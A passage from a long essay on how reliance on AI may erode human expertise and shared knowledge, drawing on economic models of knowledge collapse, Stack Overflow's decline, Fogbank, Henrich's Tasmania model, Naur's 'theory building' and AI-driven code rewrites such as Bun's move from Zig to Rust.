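Only a minority became competent, and they did it by stretching the rules. They specialised in robotic surgery early, which cut into their general training, and spent long hours with simulators and videos of operations. They also operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision, although hospital policy called for more. Beane found that these practices produced overly narrow specialists and reduced the supply of experts relative to demand.

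The robot was not an AI system, and the surgeon still made every decision and movement. Trainees lost practice because the surgeon no longer needed their help. Many also graduated with a licence to use the robot but without crucial skills, so a count of licences would overstate the number of new experts. Robotic surgery has not run out of surgeons, however. American surgeons performed more than 693,000 robot-assisted operations in 2017, 73% more than in 2012.

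### Learning from weaker mentors

Newcomers could keep their jobs and practice as much as before but still learn less, because learning depends heavily on whom they work with. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents an economic model of this in which people are novices for one period and experts for the next. Experts differ in skill, and a novice who works with an expert becomes exactly as skilled as that expert, which represents the passing on of tacit knowledge.

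Each expert's project involves N routine tasks, of which machines can do I, and novices do the rest. In Ide's numerical illustration, N is 2.7 and I is 1, so each working expert takes on 1.7 novices. There are as many novices as experts, so only the best 59% of experts (1 ÷ 1.7) get any. Because the other experts don't pass on their skills, average skill rises from one generation to the next.

If machines take over another 0.5 of the tasks, each expert needs only 1.2 novices, so 83% of experts (1 ÷ 1.2) now train somebody. Every novice still has work, but more of them learn from mediocre experts and will become mediocre mentors themselves.

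With Ide's numbers, output initially jumps by about 68%, partly because the machines are twice as productive as novices and partly because more experts can run projects. But output grows each generation by a factor of (N − I)^θ, where θ reflects how far the best experts are ahead of the others. With θ at 0.5, growth falls from about 30% a generation to about 10%. By the third generation after the change, output is slightly below what it would have been without the new machines, and it then falls further behind.

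Novices would gladly pay to work with the best experts, and the money might persuade those experts to keep more of them. But novices have no savings, and they can't borrow because a lender can't verify tacit knowledge or seize it if they fail to repay. They can offer only their labour, which the machines have just made less valuable.

In this version of the model, a profession gets worse but survives. Ide also considers what happens if machines take over so much work that each expert needs less than one novice. Some novices then find no mentor, and long-run growth collapses. If automation instead lets the best experts run many more projects, they may train more people than before. New kinds of junior work would also help.

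Early evidence on hiring is somewhat concerning. Ide cites one study in which junior employment at firms using generative AI fell by 9% relative to other firms, and another in which early-career employment fell by a relative 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI. Neither study found a comparable fall for senior staff. Other results are mixed, and a Danish study found little effect on earnings despite widespread chatbot use. None of this research shows which mentors the displaced juniors ended up with, so Ide's main mechanism is still untested for AI.

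Perhaps newcomers will learn to supervise AI systems instead, and won't need the old skills. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, think such supervision is a real new form of expertise. They compare generative AI to an elevator that takes a novice straight to a higher floor. But the novice still has to know what to do there, and they concede that people have traditionally learned this in the entry-level jobs that AI may remove. They want to rebuild apprenticeship so that novices use AI under the guidance of human mentors.

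### Whether people would learn without having to

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, extends the worry to human knowledge as a whole in *Human Compatible* (2019). Each generation has had to teach the next, because knowledge was useless unless somebody understood it. Books could store knowledge of surgery, for example, but a person still had to learn it to operate. Machines can store knowledge and act on it. Once they can keep civilisation running, the practical incentive to spend years teaching people disappears, and Russell thinks the resulting loss of human knowledge would be very hard to reverse.

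The argument assumes that people learn mainly because they have to. Shen and Tamkin's preliminary trials partly support this. In the first, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed.

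Someone who takes a shortcut in a one-hour paid task may still want to learn other things. In Shen and Tamkin's main experiment, 21 of the 25 AI users whose recordings could be analysed asked the assistant to explain something, although they had been told to work as fast as possible. Curiosity may explain some of these requests, but the participants also knew that a quiz would follow.

Chess is a better counterexample. Computers have been beating the best human players since the 1990s, but millions of people still study the game because they enjoy it and can play against each other. Few people would study depreciation rules or the signals of old telephone equipment for pleasure, so curiosity is likely to protect some domains much better than others.

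Competition can also give people a reason to learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of substituting AI for practice tended to improve more slowly. This pattern did not hold for users on the rosters of the ICPC and the IOI, elite contests that ban AI, the first for university students and the second for school pupils. Perhaps the prospect of competing without AI made them practise properly, but the data can't rule out that the contests selected people who would have learned anyway.

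So Russell's premise is too strong if it means that hardly anyone would learn without needing to. A curious programmer may still ask for an explanation. But his argument would still work with a weaker premise, that too few people would spend the years it takes to become an expert and too few institutions would pay for training such as surgical residencies.

Newcomers also need practice as well as incentives. The careers of Beane's trainees depended on learning robotic surgery, but most of them failed to become competent because they couldn't get enough practice. A domain could lose its newcomers this way long before anyone decided that teaching them was pointless. Enthusiasts might save some domains, since one newcomer a year was enough to sustain 25 experts in the earlier example. But the enthusiasts would need real cases to practise on and someone willing to let them make mistakes.

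## How individual reliance on AI can drain shared knowledge

People also learn from strangers. A programmer who spends an afternoon solving an obscure error and posts the solution online can save hundreds of others the same work, but gains almost nothing from posting it. If an AI system fixes the error in a minute, the programmer is better off, but others have no post to learn from.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), by the MIT researchers Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, models what happens when everyone relies on AI advice. In their model, the advice can benefit each person who takes it and still leave later generations worse off. In the worst case, which they call "knowledge collapse", the community's shared knowledge eventually disappears. They describe their analysis as "purely theoretical".

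### What one person's effort does for others

In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which is the same for everybody, and context-specific knowledge about the case at hand. A doctor, for example, needs to know how diseases work and what is wrong with this patient. The two kinds of knowledge are complements, so each is worth more to someone who has more of the other. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless on its own, since a doctor who records every symptom but knows nothing about disease can't choose a treatment.

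When people make an effort to learn, they gain a private signal, which is information about their own case, and produce a faint public signal, which adds to everyone's general knowledge. A doctor who works through a hard diagnosis learns a lot about the patient and perhaps a little about the disease that other doctors can use. But each contribution to general knowledge is too small to improve the contributor's own decisions, so people ignore it when they decide how hard to work. Because of this side effect, which economists call an externality, people make less effort than would be best for everyone, even without AI.

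In the basic model, AI advice concerns only the case at hand. It replaces the private signal, which was people's only reason to make an effort, so they make less effort and the public signal shrinks. General knowledge then declines, because old knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

In symbols, each person's expected payoff is

b·p(X) + c·p(X)·p(Y) − e^α/α

Here X measures how precise the community's general knowledge is, Y measures how precise the person's specific knowledge is, and p is the chance of a close enough guess at a given precision. The weights b and c add up to 1. The last term is the burden of effort e, and α, a number above 1, sets how steeply it rises. Effort and AI advice both raise Y, so good advice makes effort less useful. Because p(X) multiplies p(Y), effort helps more when general knowledge is good, and even perfect advice is useless when general knowledge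 is zero.

General knowledge passes from one generation to the next according to

1/X′ = 1/(X + k·I·e) + d

where X′ is the next generation's general knowledge, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, k is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, and d is how fast the world changes.

### When the loss feeds on itself

When general knowledge declines, effort becomes less rewarding, so people put in less of it and general knowledge declines further. Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how strongly effort responds to a change in its reward. In the model, this elasticity equals 1/(α − 1), and its critical value is 4. At that value, halving the reward for extra effort would cut people's effort to a sixteenth of its previous level.

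Below that value, a community that starts with any general knowledge settles at a single stable level above zero, which more accurate AI lowers. Above that value, the community can settle either at a high level or at zero, with a tipping point between them. More accurate AI raises the tipping point (enlarging the "basin of attraction" of the collapsed state), so a community needs more knowledge to avoid collapse. Beyond a certain accuracy, the high level no longer exists, and knowledge falls to zero however much the community started with. Just short of that threshold, a community can still hold a good deal of knowledge, so a small improvement in AI could cause a very large loss.

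Long-run welfare, meaning the average long-run payoff, first rises with AI accuracy and then falls, because improving advice that is already good helps less and less, while each loss of general knowledge hurts more as that knowledge becomes scarce. This happens even when the elasticity is below 4, though welfare then falls only gradually towards zero as accuracy increases without limit. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a separate model of people choosing between effort and AI, in which welfare can also end up lower than it was before AI.

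In the paper, knowledge collapses only if effort is elastic and advice is very accurate, and up to a point better advice makes people better off. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) corrects social media claims that the earlier paper proves AI will destroy human knowledge and that more precise AI is always worse.

### A toy version

The following illustration is much simpler than the authors' model and is not their own. Shared knowledge G runs from 0 to 1. Each year a fifth of it goes out of date and people's effort e replaces some of it:

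next year's G = 0.8G + 0.2e

Effort depends on how much people already know and on the accuracy of AI, a, which also runs from 0 to 1:

e = 4(1 − a)G − 0.5, kept between 0 and 1

Knowledge holds steady when e equals G, which gives a tipping point at G = 0.5/(3 − 4a). Without AI (a = 0), knowledge survives if it starts above 1/6. At a = 0.5, it must start above 1/2. At a = 0.625, the tipping point reaches 1, the maximum level of knowledge, and at any higher accuracy knowledge always dies out.

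Without AI, a community whose shared knowledge starts at 0.3 rises to 0.38 the next year, then 0.50, and eventually reaches 1. With a = 0.5, the same community falls to 0.26 and then 0.21. By then nobody finds effort worthwhile, and the community loses a fifth of its remaining knowledge every year.

Suppose instead that a community has full knowledge when AI of accuracy 0.7 arrives. Its knowledge falls to 0.94 after one year and 0.68 after five. From the ninth year on, nobody makes any effort. These numbers are invented and can't be used to predict how long a real decline would take. The toy version also understates the harm from moderately accurate AI. In it, such AI does no harm to a community that starts with full knowledge, but in the paper's model any increase in accuracy lowers the high level of knowledge somewhat.

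### Making advice worse on purpose

If very accurate advice discourages learning, a regulator could make it less accurate. Acemoglu and colleagues analyse "garbling", a policy of adding random noise to the AI's recommendations. Where general knowledge is in danger of collapse, the best garbling policy may have two phases. The regulator first suppresses the advice completely, so that people have to learn for themselves and general knowledge recovers. The regulator then restores the advice but permanently caps its accuracy at the level that gives the highest long-run welfare. A community with plenty of general knowledge can skip the first phase.

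In the toy version, the community using AI with accuracy 0.7 could still recover by banning the AI in year 12, when the community's knowledge has fallen to 0.19. After a six-year ban, knowledge would be just above 0.5, high enough for the community to allow AI again if its accuracy were capped at 0.5. By year 13, knowledge would have dropped below 1/6, and even a permanent ban would fail.

Kallel and El Louadi doubt that any government could limit the accuracy of AI. No company wants to make its product worse, and countries would have to agree on how to measure accuracy and check one another's compliance. They think limits within a single profession are more realistic.

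The policy also has problems within the model. Acemoglu and colleagues judge it by average welfare over an unlimited future, so they give no weight to the harm from a temporary ban, though it would matter to the patients who got worse advice during it. A regulator would also have little room for error. In very large communities, the best accuracy is 1/α times the accuracy at which collapse becomes certain. The trap exists only when α is below 1.25, so the best accuracy is more than 80% of the level that makes collapse certain, and nobody knows how to measure either number.

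A gentler remedy is to pool human knowledge better, which means raising I in the model. This always increases welfare, because it makes each person's effort contribute more and makes further effort more rewarding. It also raises the accuracy at which collapse becomes certain, but slowly, since each tenfold increase in the number of people who share knowledge raises that threshold by roughly the same amount.

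Using AI to pool knowledge could backfire. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that trains on people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data improves learning across a wide range of conditions. Local systems that each train on one topic or community do improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system makes it worse in at least one respect.

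Somebody would also have to pay for pooling knowledge. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, the economist Thiemo Fetzer argues that markets reward private predictions and neglect checking and replication. Fetzer therefore wants universities and public agencies to maintain a shared body of checked knowledge.

### The emptying of Stack Overflow

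The best real example of people ceasing to share what they learn is Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared its weekly posts with those on four similar sites before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Two were mathematics forums, chosen because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at advanced mathematics. The other two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. Anything that affected all five sites equally can't explain a difference between Stack Overflow and the others.

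Within six months, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites. The drop averaged 15% over the six months. For questions alone, the average drop was 10%, which could more easily be due to chance. Both experienced users and beginners posted less, and the votes that posts received hardly changed, so people weren't just taking their bad questions elsewhere.

In raw numbers, weekly posts went from about 60,000 to 40,000 in those six months, and to 30,000 by May 2024. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not extend the comparison, because by then language models had spread to Russia and China and improved at mathematics. The monthly totals in KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) show what happened next:

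| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts vary a little with the date of the query because they leave out deleted questions. Older questions have had longer to be deleted, so the true fall is probably steeper.

AI can't explain the whole decline in questions on Stack Overflow, since the number had almost halved before ChatGPT existed. Many programmers blame moderators who closed questions quickly and were rude to beginners. Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that moderators also went on strike in 2023. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) object in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* that comparing Stack Overflow with other websites can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of anything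 else that happened only to Stack Overflow.

These are good reasons to distrust the exact figure of 25%. But the site had been unfriendly for years and still received 1.3 million questions in 2022, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). By 2025 the yearly total was 92% lower. Meanwhile, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Other causes seem unlikely to explain most of a fall that large.

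### Did the discussion move elsewhere?

Kallel and El Louadi warn that programmers may still be reasoning through problems together where researchers can't see, such as in company wikis and private chats. If so, the shared knowledge has moved rather than shrunk.

Reddit, a large collection of public discussion forums, offers a partial test. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and technical support, with 90 hobby communities. After ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. When the researchers repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, they found "effects" as large as the published ones.

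So people did not stop asking strangers for help in general, at least in the first six months, the period the main comparison covers. This doesn't show that programmers moved to Reddit. If they had, its programming forums should have grown, but the earlier study that Ibrahim and Zaki cite found only that those forums did not decline.

The discussion is more likely to move into private chats with AI. KIberblick describes teams in which five people ask their AI agents the same question and get five slightly different answers, none of which the next person can look up. In the model, this is as harmful as ending the discussion. An AI company may still train its next system on the chats. That system would then keep what it learned from all five people, who would learn nothing from each other.

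A senior Stack Overflow executive, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), is more optimistic, saying that critics confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with its disappearance. That is fair for the existing archive, because its roughly 24 million questions are still there and AI systems have learned from them. But the danger in the model is that people stop renewing knowledge as the world changes, and an archive with few new entries gradually falls behind current software.

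None of this shows that programmers know less than they did. They may post less because they no longer need to ask, and they may put their effort into work that isn't public.

### How much people would cut back

No one has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary widely, since doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect and won't stop learning just because AI gives good answers. They propose measuring it by comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times.

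Acemoglu and colleagues have a partial answer. They agree that compulsory training makes effort less elastic, but they find that AI still erodes knowledge when elasticity is low, though it doesn't destroy it. Without a measurement of elasticity, we therefore can't tell whether a sudden collapse is possible, but their model predicts at least a slow decline either way. Even a good estimate from Kallel and El Louadi's design might not tell us whether a collapse is possible, because it would measure how people's public contributions respond to AI, whereas the critical value of 4 concerns how effort responds to its reward. That value also depends on the model's particular equations.

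The model has only one kind of effort, so it can't represent people using the effort AI saves them on other problems. For example, a programmer who no longer has to look up simple errors might spend the time on difficult problems and share the solutions. One extension lets people partly separate learning about their own case from learning that helps everyone. Collapse then requires a higher elasticity, but people still have no other problem to work on.

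Stack Overflow gives some idea of whether people do this. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to grade a sample of questions about the programming language Python. The share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8% in the three years after ChatGPT's release, while the share of basic ones fell to about 7%. People probably weren't moving their effort to harder problems, though, because the total number of questions fell so much. If those shares held across the whole site, advanced questions dropped from about 16,000 a month in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025.

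### Elders and enthusiasts

Everyone in the model is identical and makes an effort only for private gain. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins objects that real communities include older experts who teach and correct others because they want the knowledge to survive. Robbins compares them to grandmothers in hunter-gatherer societies, who keep providing for the young after their own childbearing years. AI advice doesn't remove these experts' reason to work, so they would keep adding to general knowledge when others had stopped. So would enthusiasts who study a subject for pleasure.

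Robbins is right that even a small steady contribution of this kind rules out a complete collapse, though it may not prevent a severe one. If elders add 0.02 a year to the toy community's knowledge when AI accuracy is 0.7, that knowledge settles at 0.1 instead of zero.

Experienced contributors may also leave. Kenny Ching, a researcher at the University of Auckland, followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with the highest reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). AI may not be the only reason. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) documents that experts on a smaller sister site, for developers who work with the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, began to thin out years before AI assistants arrived. These experts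 may still want to teach, but on a question-and-answer site they can only do so if somebody asks a question. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that a shrinking audience also makes answering less rewarding.

### If AI supplies the general knowledge

The basic model assumes that AI never discovers anything general, which Kallel and El Louadi consider its most vulnerable assumption. They point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. In 2026, AI systems also proved many new results in mathematics.

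Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to include "synthetic data", which AI systems generate themselves. They think it can produce real discoveries where a machine can check the results, as in the game of Go or in formal proofs. In the extension, AI adds a fixed amount to general knowledge in each period, which keeps that knowledge from falling to zero. More accurate AI advice still reduces both knowledge and human effort. But AI discoveries encourage people to learn, because someone with more general knowledge gets more out of studying their own case.

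If the advice becomes accurate enough, however, this encouragement is too weak to matter. In the toy version with a = 0.9, nobody makes any effort even when shared knowledge is complete. If AI discoveries add 0.15 a year, shared knowledge still settles at 0.75, all of it produced by AI. The paper's equations allow the same outcome. As advice approaches perfection, human effort shrinks towards zero, but AI discoveries keep general knowledge above zero. With enough discoveries, people could make better decisions than they did before AI.

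This counts as a success in the model because its measure of welfare includes only the quality of decisions and the effort people make. Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that people can use general knowledge as soon as it exists, without working to absorb it. In the model, a treatment that no doctor understood would count as much as one that every doctor could explain.

People may not even need the general knowledge. The model treats the accuracy of AI advice as fixed, although Kallel and El Louadi propose to test the model by seeing whether the advice eventually gets worse as human knowledge declines. In the model, the advice becomes useless only because people no longer know enough to apply it, and that assumption is doubtful for the most capable systems. A patient can benefit from the right pill without knowing any medicine, and Acemoglu and colleagues themselves imagine an AI agent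 that trades on an investor's behalf.

All the harm in the model comes from worse decisions. But if an AI system has the general knowledge and acts on it, decisions could stay good after human knowledge has gone. Anyone who thinks such a society would still be in trouble must either doubt that its decisions would stay good if nobody could check them, or value human understanding for reasons other than its effect on decisions.

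## Whether lost expertise can be recovered

Experts who retire usually leave something behind, such as manuals, records, finished products or a system that still does the work. The accounting firm AccComp relearned fixed-asset accounting partly from an offline copy of its old program, but it could also ask consultants and colleagues who knew the subject. If nobody who knows the subject is left, people must either reconstruct the expertise from what remains or learn it from an AI system that has it.

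### Building a bomb from written physics

Nuclear weapons design is a good test of how much documents preserve, because so much of the underlying science is written down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) use the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that the work also depends on tacit knowledge. They argue that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in "an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. Building them again would be closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

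The physicists of the Manhattan Project thought that the hard part of building the bomb was producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory, since he expected the design work to be simple. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, a large number of them on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

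Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years after the war to test a copy. Los Alamos took a little over two years from its opening to its first test. This comparison exaggerates the importance of tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union also had to build reactors and make its own plutonium, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions.

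Nuclear weapons could be uninvented only in a qualified sense. A later team would know that a bomb is possible and would have the published physics and far better computers, so lost expertise would make rebuilding slower and more expensive, but not impossible. Some people would welcome that delay. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that make disarmament harder to reverse.

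How much tacit knowledge an organisation can preserve depends on why it is tacit. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi as allowing that some of it may be impossible to write down. An interviewer can get what experts never wrote down from them before they retire, but if they can't put it into words, they have to train a successor.

### Fogbank

In the 2000s, the United States had to relearn how to make a material for its nuclear warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, wanted to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched Trident missiles, and needed a classified material codenamed Fogbank that had last been made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NNSA "had kept few records of the process" and that almost all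 the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left. The refurbishment was delayed by more than a year, according to Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*.

GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. The full cost is harder to establish because, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*, the NNSA had no consistent way of setting a cost baseline for the W76.

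The Los Alamos laboratory's own account, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), suggests that better records might not have been enough. The new plant followed the old process, but the material came out wrong. Scientists eventually found that the original process depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which a modern cleaning step removed. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s hadn't known that the impurity mattered. They could have taught the process but not fully explained why it worked, so even a long interview with them might have missed the problem.

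The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation rejects the idea that Fogbank shows an erosion of expertise. It argues that GAO's report describes a badly managed programme, and GAO did blame the NNSA for failing to manage one of its highest risks effectively. Both explanations can be true. Better managers would have started earlier or had a substitute ready, but making Fogbank was high-risk partly because so few people remembered how to do it.

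The NNSA managed to make Fogbank again. It had money, working chemists and old warheads that still contained the original material. The chemists had lost only one recipe and still understood chemistry. People trying to recover a whole domain would have much less to build on.

### Skills that small groups lose

A group can also lose a skill gradually while it is still teaching it. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) proposes a model of how this happens, based on the history of Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. Archaeological and later written evidence indicates that Tasmanians lost several technologies over the next 8,000 years or so, probably including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears and boomerangs.

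In the model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most learners end up worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or ingenuity, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average skill of the group changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much the copies vary. A large group is more likely to include somebody who learns unusually well. Skill therefore grows if N is above e^(α/β − 0.577) and declines if N is below it.

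Suppose, using invented values, that α/β is 5 for a fairly simple skill and 8 for a difficult one. The simple skill needs about 83 learners to persist and the difficult one about 1,700, so a community of 500 would keep the first and gradually lose the second. *Demography*, a chapter that teaches readers to simulate the model, points out that the same way of learning can preserve simple skills and destroy complex ones.

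In the earlier example of retiring experts, one newcomer a year was enough to maintain a group of 25, provided that each newcomer fully learned the job. In Henrich's model, most learners copy skills imperfectly, so a profession that has shrunk to that size could get steadily worse at difficult work even with every post filled.

Critics dispute both the history and the model. Tasmanians may have given up some tools because they no longer needed them, for example if they could get better food than fish. Dwight Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, argued that differences in hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on the demands of their environments than on population size. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, objected that Henrich's result depends on everyone copying the most skilled person. If children mostly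 learn from their parents, group size matters much less.

Henrich's model has some experimental support. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (Derex, Beugin and colleagues, 2013), groups of 2 to 16 people designed virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, and the larger groups were better at preserving the complicated net design. However, a computer task is very different from 8,000 years of history. It is also unclear how well the model fits modern professions, which have textbooks and recordings of their best practitioners. These should reduce α, at least for whatever people can learn from a book or a video.

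### How a program dies

In software, the written record is as complete as it could be, because the code specifies exactly what the computer does. But the computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers' main product is a "theory" in their heads, rather than the code. A programmer who has this theory can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with, why each part of the code is as it is, and how best to fit in something new.

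On this view, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may still run and produce useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently.

Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. One group wrote it, and a second group took over to extend it. The second group had the full annotated code and extensive design notes, and could ask the first group for advice. Even so, several of its proposals added patches instead of using features already built into the compiler's structure. The first group noticed this at once and offered simple solutions that used those features. About ten years later, after other people had maintained the compiler without the first group's help, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made that structure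 useless.

Naur concluded that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from documentation alone. He advised new teams to throw away the old code and solve the problem again so that they would form their own theory. One compiler is weak evidence for such a strong claim. Programmers can also learn things that aren't in the documentation by running someone else's code, changing a line and seeing what breaks.

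### Projects that lose everyone who knew them

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and change, offer a larger test. A project's truck factor is the smallest number of people who would have to leave (or be hit by a truck) before the project was in serious trouble. A project with a truck factor of one depends on a single person's understanding.

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, estimated truck factors for 1,932 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They assumed that whoever created a file and made most of the changes to it knew it best. A project's truck factor was the size of the smallest group of these main authors who together covered at least half of its files. It was one in 57% of projects and two in another 25%.

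In 315 projects (16%), all of these key developers had left at some point. Of those, 128 (41%) survived because at least one new developer took on a comparable role, usually within a year. In 86% of the survivors, only one person did so. In about half of the survivors, every new key developer had contributed to the project before the others left, while in the rest at least one was a newcomer.

These newcomers are evidence against Naur's view, because they took over programs whose main authors had stopped working on them. But they didn't always work from the code alone, and a former maintainer can often still answer questions by email. When Avelino and colleagues asked the new developers what had helped them, the most common answer, given by 12 of 29, was friendly and active owners or members.

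The other 59% don't prove Naur right either, since a project may stop because nobody wants it any more. Some of the departures may also have been long breaks. Avelino and colleagues counted developers as gone after a year without activity, but 18% of key developers in their data had come back after a longer absence. Developers also disagree about whether a low truck factor is dangerous. In an earlier survey reported in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), developers of 24 projects accepted that losing the people the paper's method identified would cause trouble, and developers of 27 disagreed.

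A measure that treats authorship as a sign of knowledge could be badly misleading for code written by AI. A programmer who approves 10,000 lines from an AI agent might count as the expert on all of them.

### Two large programs rewritten by AI

Following Naur's advice to start again used to be very expensive. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) recalls a famous warning from 2000 that rewriting code from scratch is the worst strategic mistake a software company can make, then lists several large companies that have recently done it and argues that AI has changed the economics. But Naur wanted programmers to rewrite the code because they would understand what they had written. If AI writes the new program, the team may still lack a theory of it.

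Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, is the best-documented case. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote a guide based on this discussion. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and a fourth fixed them. The copies later fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then worked on failing tests until the whole test suite passed.

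The change added just over a million lines. Reading them all in 11 days would have meant reading more than one line a second, day and night. Sumner read "a lot of the code" alongside the Zig original and otherwise checked that the copies of Claude reviewing the code were catching discrepancies.

Sumner chose a close, mechanical translation so that the team could still maintain the program, and says that anyone who understands the Zig version understands the Rust one. This is plausible for most of the code. The translation kept the original structure and comments, so the team's understanding of the program, which Naur calls its theory, still applies to the new version.

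The mistakes in the translation show where that fails. Sumner reports 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and stopped working, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line ran a step and checked its result. Zig always runs the step, but the released version of the Rust program leaves out the whole line, including the step, so a feature that reloads edited files sometimes broke. A programmer who relied on knowledge of the Zig version would have misread that line.

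*My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) is much more critical. Andrew Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with the Bun project, so he is hardly neutral, but he reasonably asks why anyone should trust the test suite to catch the bugs in a million new lines when it missed the ones that made Sumner want to leave Zig. He calls those lines "unreviewed", which is true of many of them only if AI reviewers don't count. Sumner can point out that the new version fixes 128 bugs found in the last Zig release. But neither the tests nor the fixes show how much of the new code any person understands.

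GitHub's rewrite was slower and involved more people. The company moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub, who led the work, describes it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*. In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) reports that the rewrite took about 14.5 weeks and $120,000 of AI use. Agents wrote most of the code and teammates reviewed the work, but Jovanović notes that no human read all of the code. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team kept releasing new versions while making the change in 128 batches, an average of more than 6,000 lines each, with automated tests and human review.

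In both cases, people know what the program is for, how it is organised and how they had it tested, and they can direct an AI system to repair it. Nobody seems to have measured how well they could manage on their own. Researchers could test this by planting faults in the old and new versions, turning the AI off and comparing how long the engineers take to fix them. They could also have the engineers predict what a proposed change would do before anyone ran it.

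Bun and Copilot are easy cases in one respect, because each began as an older program that its team already knew. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a program that started with no human-written code and grew to about a million lines in five months, under a team that began with three engineers, so there is no earlier version to compare it with. *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) mentions the view that code becomes a legacy system as soon as an agent writes it without a person making each decision. In Naur's terms, such a program might never have been fully alive. Its engineers would still know what they asked for and which results they rejected, which a stranger could not learn from the code.

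### Learning from chess and Go programs

The AI system that wrote a program can explain it at any time, unlike in the Fogbank case, where nobody was left to ask. But an AI system may have abilities it cannot explain, which people would have to learn from it by example, as apprentices do.

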